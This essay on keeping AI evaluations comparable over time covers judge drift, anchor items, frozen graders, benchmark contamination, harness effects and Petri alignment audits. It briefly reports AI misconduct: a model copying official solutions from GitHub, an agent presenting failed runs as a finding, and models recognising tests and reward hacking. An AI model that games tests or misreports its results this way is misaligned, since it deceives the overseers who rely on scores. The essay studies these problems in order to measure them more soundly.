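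A hash can't show that people did the work or that nobody else has read it. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test in which agents re-analyse old scientific data, makes a similar distinction. Its procedure can prove that the answers never entered the agent's workspace, but not that the papers were absent from the model's training data. Inside an AI company, even unpublished work is exposed, because AI agents write code and read documents in the same systems the researchers use. Researchers preparing a sealed item would have to keep their notes off those systems from the beginning, and an outside body should hold the file.

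When custodians test an agent on an item, the agent's working notes contain the question and perhaps the answer, and a company might later train on those notes. Custodians should therefore retire the item after using it, but only for models whose training data the company collected afterwards. A frozen model gets no further training, so custodians can test it on the item at any time. For the same reason, they should test all the current models on an item in the same session.

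The number of items limits how precise the test can be. Suppose an archive holds 60 items and a model recovers about half of them. Using all 60 at once gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Using ten a year makes the set last six years, but each year's result has a standard error of nearly 16 points, so only a very large change would be detectable.

### One item from sealing to scoring

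Suppose that in 2027 three people study a probe meant to detect lies from a model's internal activity. The probe is right 94% of the time on the usual test. They notice that most of the false statements in the test contain the word "not". When they balance the test so that "not" is equally common in true and false statements, accuracy falls to 58%.

1. The team writes down the question ("Does this probe detect lying?") and packs it with the model, the data, the code and the papers they had read. They split their finding into three claims: accuracy falls below 60% on balanced statements, the probe was responding to negation, and retraining on balanced statements brings accuracy back above 75%. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) divides its hidden findings in the same way. If a claim has two possible readings, the team chooses one now. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026),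 in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, recommend freezing claims before any check, so that nobody can swap in an easier one.
2. They record which parts people did, add the random string, publish the hash and give the file to the custodian.
3. In 2030, the custodian opens the item on a disconnected machine and runs a frozen model from 2026 and the current AI researcher, several times each. Both get the question and the materials but not the claims. As a control, the custodian also asks each model for the answer without the materials. A model that mentions negation straight away may have seen the finding somewhere.
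4. Graders who don't know which model wrote which report compare the conclusions with the three claims. Each of the agent's claims can earn credit for only one of the team's. *Operationalizing open-ended biological discovery across single-cell representations* (2026) uses this rule to stop one broad statement from counting as several discoveries.
5. In one run, the new AI makes five claims. Two match the fall in accuracy and the recovery after retraining. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.5. The frozen model finds all three claims and adds nothing else, so it scores 1.
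6. The new AI has blamed sentence length instead of negation. The custodian asks people to test the probe on statements of equal length, with and without "not". If negation still misleads the probe and length makes no difference, the new AI was wrong. If length turns out to be the cause, the sealed finding was wrong and the higher score went to the worse answer.
7. The custodian publishes the item with all the prompts, answers and verdicts, and marks it as spent.

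Step 6 is possible because an experiment can settle the dispute. A conceptual memo would not allow this step, so the archive could show only that the AI's conclusion differs from the memo's.

### How human is the human record?

A sealed set made today may already contain AI work. In 2025, Kobak and colleagues used a sudden rise in words that chatbots favour to estimate that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. AI now produces whole papers too. Eigner and colleagues report that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, all clearly labelled, in October 2026 alone. AI-written paragraphs in human papers usually have no such label.

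One response is to collect text from before ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a site called Low-background Steel that points to such collections, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. The name refers to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which physicists valued for sensitive instruments because it contained no fallout. The date on a document doesn't prove its age, as talkie's modern introductions to old books show. An archive should use copies captured before the cutoff and unaltered since.

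Such text is useful for studying how people wrote and reasoned, but it is a poor rediscovery test because nearly every current model was trained on it. It also contains little about the systems alignment researchers study now, so a paper from 2021 can't show how people would judge evidence that a 2026 agent is scheming.

Human findings can also be wrong. People may leave work unpublished because they doubt it. A set of unpublished memos could therefore be less reliable than the published literature, and an AI that failed to reproduce their findings might be showing good judgment. Before sealing a finding, the custodian should have a second team try to replicate it, or at least record how confident its authors were.

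The share of AI-written text in a paper is also a poor guide to who did the research. A chemist who asks a chatbot to correct the English in an abstract has still done the chemistry. Another chemist might write every word of a paper about an analysis that an AI designed and ran. That paper would pass a test for AI-written text, but it would be useless as a baseline for how people design an analysis.

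## Keeping the judges' standard fixed

Most research can't be scored automatically, so someone has to judge it. An archive can preserve a study from 2026 and the rating reviewers gave it, but not the standard they applied. Suppose one panel gives that study 6 out of 10, and in 2030 another panel gives an AI's study 7. The AI's work may be better, or reviewers may have become more generous. Judge drift is a change in the verdict on the same work, and it spoils the comparison even if every file in the archive is intact. To detect it, someone has to judge the old work again.

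### How voters became harsher on unchanged models

The largest study of judge drift in AI uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It kept many old models in use for months, so the public judged the same models repeatedly.

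Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. They included models with published weights, as well as dated versions that developers present as fixed, and excluded 23 model names that could have pointed to different models over time. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

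As far as the team could measure, harder questions from visitors didn't explain the rise. It was still 1.57 points a month after the team controlled for the language, subject, difficulty and length of each request, and it was 1.30 on easy English requests. Changes to the website didn't explain the rise either. But the published log contains no text, so the team could control only for the labels attached to each request. A shift in the questions that the labels don't capture could account for part of the rise.

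A change in who was voting can't explain all of the increase in harshness, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. (The log identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.) Newcomers' first recorded votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points per month. A laboratory therefore can't keep its standard fixed just by keeping the same reviewers, or restore it by hiring new ones.

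The most likely reason is that people got used to better AI. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, which suggests they adjusted gradually. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters began to expect more of an answer or became better at noticing its flaws. They also can't separate the effect of better models from anything else that grew steadily over the same months.

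This drift hid a great deal of progress. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site went from 19.4% to 20.6% over the same period. Anyone who looked only at that share would have concluded that the answers had not improved. In alignment research the opposite error would be more dangerous, because reviewers who became more lenient could hide a decline.

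### Why comparisons drift less than absolute verdicts

A vote for "both are bad" is an absolute verdict, since the voter compares the answers with a standard in their head. Choosing the better answer is a relative verdict. Let q_A and q_B be the quality that the voter sees in the two answers, and let r be the lowest quality the voter accepts. Then:

- the voter chooses "both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r
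- otherwise, the voter prefers A if q_A > q_B

Suppose two answers deserve scores of 6 and 4. If the voter's threshold is 5, the voter accepts only the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both but would still say the first is better.

The 2024 votes fit this well. From January to August, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share at one point fell 9.4 points below its May level. That fall may mean little, because those early months had few votes on a small set of models, but it is a reason not to assume that relative verdicts never drift. They would also drift if reviewers changed what they valued, for instance if they came to prefer short reports to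 thorough ones.

Relative verdicts are also noisy. According to the newsletter Justified Posteriors, human experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 70% of the time in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. If every pair has a better item and each expert independently picks it with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 70% implies that p is about 82%. Only if their mistakes are independent would a majority of five such experts be right about 95% of the time. Adding more experts won't correct a mistake they all make, such as being impressed by the same misleading graph.

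A more serious limitation is that a comparison doesn't show whether either item is good enough. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if the evidence for its safety is adequate, and that evidence could be better than last year's and still be inadequate. Chen and colleagues suggest asking judges each time which item is better and whether each is acceptable.

### Correcting ratings with unchanged work

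If judges rate some unchanged items, called anchors, in every period, researchers can estimate the drift from the change in those ratings and subtract it from the ratings of everything else. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that had each received at least 10,000 votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the votes on its own pairs. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in the share of "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. The rise was statistically significant for 17 of the 18 models before the correction and for three afterwards. One model had a significant downward trend after the correction, so the method works much better on average than it does for some individual items.

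The Duke University study described earlier, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used the same approach with far less data. In each of two waves, usually a few weeks apart, 63 researchers rated six AI ideas and a human-written idea that stayed unchanged as the control. Each researcher's control came from a recent paper in their field and had the same format as the AI ideas, and nobody was told that it would return. The AI ideas' ratings rose by 0.29 points and the control's by 0.44, so the AI ideas lost about 0.15 points relative to the control.

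The control's average rise of 0.44 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 12% of the time. The interval for the corrected gain ran from −0.77 to 0.45. So the study didn't establish that the researchers' standards had risen or fallen on average, or that the AI's ideas had become worse. It still showed that a gain of 0.29 is too small to count as progress when the average rating of unchanged ideas can move by 0.44.

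Individual ratings moved much more than the average. The study measured test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's second ratings match their first. It was 0.586 on a scale where 1 means that everybody repeats their rating exactly. Roughly 59% of the variation in ratings therefore reflected lasting differences, such as one person's control idea being better than another's, and the rest came from people changing their minds or rating inconsistently. The change in a person's rating had a standard deviation of about 2.24 points. For 95% confidence that one person's opinion of one idea has really changed, the rating must move by

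1.96 × 2.24 ≈ 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Asking one reviewer to reread one old paper therefore reveals almost nothing about drift. Averaging over 63 people reduces the standard error to 2.24/√63, or 0.28 points, which is still too large to detect a rise of 0.44 points reliably. Detecting that rise four times out of five would take about 200 people with one control each.

Written criteria didn't solve the problem. The researchers also rated eight specific qualities, on scales with examples explaining each level. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings was moderate for originality (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and poor for clarity (0.28). But the study found no significant change in how much each quality counted towards the overall rating. The researchers seem to have kept roughly the same priorities but applied them inconsistently.

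### When one anchor misleads

The correction assumes that judges' standards change equally for the anchor and for everything else. Other figures from the Duke study cast doubt on this. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second wave had also appeared in the first, so the study had more unchanged items than its main correction used. Among the AI ideas that did differ between the waves, ratings rose by 0.57 points. If the average rise over all six was 0.29, the repeated AI ideas must have changed by roughly

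(6 × 0.29 − 3.22 × 0.57) / 2.78 ≈ −0.03 points.

This is approximate, because the number of repeated ideas varied by person. But if the researchers had become 0.44 points more generous towards everything, their ratings of the repeated AI ideas should have risen by about that much too. In a separate group, 24 people rated the same seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points (confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51).

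The control's rise may have been mostly noise, or people may have become more generous only toward the human-written ideas. Either way, subtracting the full 0.44 from the AI ideas' ratings would be a mistake, and some of the apparent gain could be real. Whether the AI seems to have improved therefore depends on the choice of anchor.

### Judging old and new work together

An archive for alignment research should therefore contain many anchors, including good and bad work by both people and AI. If each of 63 reviewers rated four anchors instead of one, the margin of error on the average drift would fall from about 0.56 points to 0.28, provided the changes in a reviewer's four ratings were independent. They won't be entirely independent, since a reviewer who becomes more generous probably rates several items higher at once, so the archive also needs enough reviewers.

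Finished reports make better anchors than archived models because both the question and the answer stay fixed. The unchanged models on Chatbot Arena still received new questions, so the answers people judged changed from month to month.

Reviewers should rate the anchors in every period, mixed in with new work and without knowing who wrote what or when. Hiding the date is harder here than on Chatbot Arena, because a study of GPT-4 is easy to date. Editors could replace model names with neutral labels, although the methods might still reveal the date. Reviewers may also remember an anchor they have rated before. With a large pool of anchors, years could pass before any reviewer saw the same one twice.

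The archive's maintainers can test the drift correction as Chen and colleagues tested theirs, by leaving out one anchor, estimating the drift from the others, and checking whether the omitted anchor's corrected rating stays the same. If the correction works for human-written anchors but fails for AI-written ones, the two kinds need separate corrections. Schools and test makers have long used a related method, which links scores from different exams through questions that the exams share.

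Suppose a panel accepts 60% of an AI's research reports in 2026 and 75% of its new ones in 2028. The panel also judges the same 100 anchors in both years, accepting 50 in 2026 and 62 in 2028. By this estimate, the panel has become more lenient by 12 points and would have accepted about 63% of the new reports at its 2026 standard, which removes most of the apparent improvement. But if the panel accepted 18 anchors it had once rejected and rejected six it had accepted, the margin of error on the 12 points is about 9 either way. The corrected figure could then be anywhere from about 54% to 72%, even before counting the uncertainty in the other ratings. The AI's work might have improved, or it might have become slightly worse.

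The developer should publish both figures, 75% at the current standard and about 63% at the old one. The old standard isn't necessarily the right one. If reviewers have learned since 2026 that a certain control is unnecessary, accepting more reports is reasonable. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that when users' needs have really grown, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. The fixed-standard figure is useful because it shows that the standard has moved, so someone can ask why. It will become less informative as new research becomes less like the anchors.

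Reviewers can compare a new report directly with an old one on a similar question. They apply their current standard to both, which removes most of the effect of any change in that standard. These comparisons are worth collecting even if absolute ratings are the main measure, since a large disagreement between the two would be a sign of drift.

### What a frozen AI grader can do

Human reviewers are expensive, and an AI grader can read far more reports. If a developer archives the grader's weights and harness, the grader can apply nearly the same standard in 2031 as in 2026, with small variations between machines.

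Upgrading the grader can reintroduce drift. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. Developers now shape their models' characters deliberately, so a new version may grade differently even if it is no better or worse at spotting errors. Before Anthropic replaces the Claude grader behind its 26% estimate, it could have the old and new versions grade the same tasks and measure the difference.

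An AI grader can also preserve a human standard. The Duke team fitted its evaluator to ratings that 41 faculty members gave in the first wave, first adjusting the evaluator's scores on each quality and then learning how much each quality counted. On ideas held back from the fitting, the evaluator's prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted every quality equally. The equal-weight version is easy to beat, however. The held-back ideas also came from the same system as the rest, so the result doesn't show that the evaluator would match the faculty members' judgment of a very different kind of idea.

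A frozen grader's main weakness is judging unfamiliar work. A grader from 2026 might reject a sound method from 2030 because its training data did not include the theory behind the method. It might also accept a flawed study because the flaw was unknown when the grader was trained. Nobody seems to have tested old graders on much newer research, so it is unclear how quickly this becomes a problem. The laboratory should also keep the archived grader out of training. If AI researchers are trained on its scores, they will learn to exploit whatever it overlooks, and the scores will rise without any improvement in the research.

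### AI graders' preference for AI work

A grader biased towards AI-written work would distort comparisons with a human baseline. It might rate an AI study from 2030 above a better human study from 2025.

Current models also make mistakes that a research grader should catch. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of these tests in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that also mistook these failures for a result would accept the finding. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that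 models in this round fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results, both skills a research grader needs.

How strongly models favour their own work is hard to measure, because the work may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. One solution is to compare a judge with other judges of the same texts. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for feedback on stories. A Gemma judge favoured feedback from a smaller Gemma model by 3.80 percentage points more than the other judges did, and for a Llama judge the difference was 2.63 points. Garg also found only a slight preference for a judge's own model family. However, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference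 and could make it worse.

Even a small, constant bias in a grader can look like drift. Suppose a frozen Claude grader adds three points to work that resembles its own. AI researchers from 2026 would get those points, but those from 2030 might write too differently to get them. The 2030 scores would then be three points lower even if the research was just as good.

Having graders from different developers vote, as in the study of story feedback, can reduce bias, although models trained on similar text may share a bias that voting won't remove. The archive should also hide who wrote each report, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels alone can sway a judge. Even without a label, a model may still favour a familiar style. Graders should have access to code and data as well as the written report. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*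 (2026) concludes that the AI reviewer Stanford Agentic Reviewer can't be trusted on its own, and that reviewing the artifacts behind a paper exposed three kinds of failure.

People and a frozen grader can also check each other. Suppose that in 2026 they agree on 80% of the anchors. If in 2030 they agree on only 60% of those same anchors, the people have probably changed, because neither the grader nor the anchors have. If they still agree on 80% of the anchors but on only 60% of the new reports, either the grader can't grade the new work reliably or the new work is misleading the people. To find out which, reviewers would have to rerun the experiments from some of the disputed reports.

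## Keeping benchmark scores comparable over time

A benchmark score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model, even when a program does the scoring and there are no reviewers whose standards could drift. Nobody can work out the reason later from the score alone.

### What a bare score leaves out

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI coding from 2024 until early 2026. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

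Developers have reported SWE-bench Verified scores for different sets of problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch uses 484, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, software environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who compared an old Epoch score with a new one would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the models. Epoch re-ran the most important models and now shows only the new results by default.

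Scores on this benchmark also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on it from three models in two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-run scores can differ by about 4 points by chance alone. Averaging five runs of each model reduces that to about 2 points.

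A score that somebody can use years later therefore needs to come with:

- the exact test items, including a list of any that the tester left out
- the answer key or hidden tests, and the program that applies them
- the harness, including time limits, token limits and network access
- the exact model version and its settings
- the number of runs and the result on every item in each run
- error bars, with a note on whether they cover variation between runs, between items or both
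- the full transcript and final answer from every run.

Transcripts take up the most space, but they can reveal that a score is false. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a study of a later coding benchmark, reports that one frontier model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### How much the harness alone can change a score

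Dan and colleagues also ran three open-weight models on the same 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. One of these, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. The models solved these percentages of the tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
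| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness made little difference to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling's varied by 7.5 points, so a correction worked out on one model can't be applied to another. For example, GLM-5.3 scored one point higher in Pi than in mini-swe-agent. If an archive held only Inkling's Pi score of 84.1%, and someone used GLM-5.3's difference to convert it, they would estimate 83.1% for mini-swe-agent, but Inkling actually scored 89.9%.

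Larger gaps appear on public leaderboards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness. These figures come from a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to the 9.5-point gap.

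The harness can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent model rankings are across harnesses. Reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

An archive should keep its old harness in working order and use it to test new models. The old harness may lower a new model's score, for example by stopping commands that need several minutes to run. Testing the new model in a current harness as well would show whether this is happening.

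### How SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful baseline

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that had vague problem descriptions and tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 in August 2024.

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Such saturation is common. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) sorts 1,079 curves of record scores on older benchmarks by shape. In 378 of them, the record came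 close to its final level early and then barely rose.

Faulty tests had lowered the highest score a model could fairly earn on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score 83.6%, so a model scoring 80.9% had very little room for genuine improvement.

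A model could still exceed that ceiling if it remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out. It apparently knew the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a GPT-5.2 chat model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some problems. Contamination is particularly harmful when the answer key is faulty, because a model that has seen the answer passes tests that a better programmer fails.

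On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The paper reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

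In October, Dan and colleagues published a corrected version after repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89. Scores on the old version don't carry over to the new one. But in 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that control grading, so anyone who had archived the models' answers could grade them again without rerunning the models. Most of the other repairs changed the instructions, so the old models would have to try those tasks again.

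Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the corrected tasks, so the benchmark is nearly useless for measuring further progress, but it can still reveal a decline. Dan and colleagues point out that if a new system fails a task that all recent ones solve, someone should investigate. If an AI researcher's successor failed 30 of the 642 tasks instead of four, the decline would be obvious. However, all these tasks are older than the models, so memorised solutions could hide such a decline.

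Maintainers often replace the easy tasks, which changes the meaning of a score again. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, another test of coding agents, removed saturated tasks, repaired others and changed the time and computing resources allowed. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks and the maintainers drop 30 that every model solves, its score falls from 80% to 71% although the model has not changed.

Safety benchmarks need the same upkeep. Chen and colleagues, the Anthropic team whose agents worked on ten alignment failures in August 2026, warn that benchmarks need "model-specific curation" because tasks become easier for more capable models. Curation keeps a test informative, but successive generations of models are then evaluated on different tests.

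### Linking two tests through shared items

Two different tests can share a scale if some items appear in both. The simplest version uses the Rasch model, in which the probability that a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The predictions depend only on the difference between θ and b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Each analysis therefore has to choose its own zero point.

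Suppose a laboratory writes one test in 2026 and a harder one in 2028, and sets zero each time at the average difficulty of that year's test. The 2026 model has an ability of 0.4 on the first scale, so it solves an item of average difficulty 60% of the time. The 2028 model has an ability of 0.5 on the second scale and solves an average item 62% of the time. It looks as if there was almost no progress. But both tests contain the same five anchor items, whose difficulties the laboratory estimated separately each year:

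| Anchor | Difficulty in 2026 | Difficulty in 2028 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | −0.2 | −1.5 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| D | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| E | 1.3 | −1.7 | 3.0 |

Four of the anchors give a difference of about 1.2 units between the scales. Anchor E has become much easier than the others, perhaps because its answer has leaked into training data, so the laboratory leaves it out. On the 2026 scale, the new model's ability is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. It would solve an average item from the 2026 test about 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the old model. If the laboratory had kept anchor E, the shift would have been 1.56 and the gain would have looked more than a quarter larger than it was.

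This check works only if most of the anchors are sound. If all five had leaked, their results would still agree and the laboratory would overestimate the gain. Some anchors should therefore stay unpublished.

The formula also shows why saturated tests are poor baselines. For n items of similar difficulty, the standard error of an ability estimate is 1/√(nP(1 − P)). With 500 items, the standard error is 0.09 for a model that solves half of them and 0.45, five times as large, for one that solves 99%.

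PIRLS's *Achievement Scaling Methodology* (2023), from an international study of children's reading, uses a similar model and calculates the probability of a pupil's whole set of answers by multiplying the probabilities of each answer. This assumes that, for a pupil of given ability, getting one item right doesn't make getting another right more likely. AI benchmarks can easily violate this assumption. For example, a model that has seen one project's code in training may do better on every problem from that project.

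The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tracked American pupils' reading since 1971. Its best-known failure came in 1986, when the reading results of 9- and 17-year-olds fell implausibly far in two years. Many of the questions were unchanged, but their order, booklets and time limits were different. In 1988, NAEP gave the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils and found that the changes in presentation explained much of the fall. The statisticians concluded that anyone who wants to measure change should keep the test the same. For an AI benchmark, this means that shared items are reliable anchors only if the harness that presents them also stays the same.

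AI researchers can give a new test to an old model, whereas NAEP can't test the 9-year-olds of 1984 again. A laboratory that keeps its old models runnable can therefore link two tests that have no items in common by giving both to the same models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in this way for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

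score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that took several benchmarks provide the links, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

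The scale also needs a fixed zero and unit size. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index, which now covers 41 benchmarks, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch refits everything as new results arrive, so an old model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. An archive should keep the underlying scores and the code, or at least the date it copied an index value.

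One problem with the index is that many of its scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. It also reduces each model to one number, although Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test involving images. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, likewise lists separate abilities among the caveats to using the Rasch model for AI. This is a serious gap for detecting research drift, because an AI researcher could become much better at programming and slightly worse at noticing weak controls, and its index value would rise.

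### Audits in which the test is also an AI

Alignment audits are harder to keep fixed. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model reads a short scenario, invents a user, simulates any tools, and talks to the target model. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviours such as sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

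Each new version of Petri has changed the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 new scenarios, rewritten versions of old ones, and a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. For Claude models, the rewriting and the filter together reduced signs of recognising the test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and the models missed them. A better score on version 2.0 than on version 1 may therefore reflect the changed scenarios rather than a safer model.

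Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An add-on can now run tests with a model's real system prompt and harness. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores from 1 to 10, whereas Anthropic published its version 2.0 results on a scale from 0 to 1. The realism filter is off by default. Scores are easy to convert between the two scales, but no formula can correct for a change of scenario.

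Results can change a great deal even within one version. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave extra material to auditors testing models for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on impossible coding tasks. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark, one average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the effect remained when the auditor saw only a summary of that benchmark. Giving auditors a real codebase lowered scores, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

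*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much the target, auditor and judge models each affect scores, using a similar tool and eight Norwegian scenarios. The choice of target explained about 52% of the variation in scores that the other two roles didn't account for. The equivalent figures were 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. Judges differed mainly in how high they scored overall, so much of their effect should disappear when the same judge compares two targets. The auditor's effect doesn't disappear, because different auditors draw out different behaviour.

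The auditor is the most important part to freeze because replacing it means holding new conversations, which requires a working copy of the old target. A new judge can simply grade the stored conversations again. Anthropic's published results for Petri 2.0 used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors. Petri's code is public, but outside researchers can't repeat that audit through Anthropic's API because Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4.5 from it in November. An archive would do better to include at least one auditor and one judge with open weights, along with the scenarios, scoring instructions and settings.

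Audits also need repeating. In the Norwegian study, the score from a single run of a safety-trained model was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the average of ten runs. The average of nine runs was typically only 0.9 points away, but this understates the error because those nine runs were among the ten. If the runs are independent, an average of ten would typically be nearly 3 points from the true value.

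A frozen audit will become less realistic over time, and later models may have seen its scenarios in training. When a laboratory adopts a new version, it should run both versions on several archived models. If every model scores lower on the new version, the drop probably comes from the change in the audit rather than from the models. If the difference varies from model to model, the laboratory can't convert old scores with a single correction and should keep running the old audit alongside the new one.

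### What the law requires developers to keep

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request.

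That would help an official interpret a score, but it wouldn't be enough to rerun the test. Five conversations are a small part of an audit such as Petri 2.0, which produced 362 for each model. The duty also concerns documentation, so a developer could apparently fulfil it without keeping the model or harness working.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 came closer. It would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. But it covered only the test procedure. Without the old model, outsiders could have given the same test to a new one but couldn't have checked the original score. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with an agreement to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53,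 which requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Anyone planning an archive therefore shouldn't rely on the June wording, and should check both the act and the EU code for later changes.

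## Telling drift from progress

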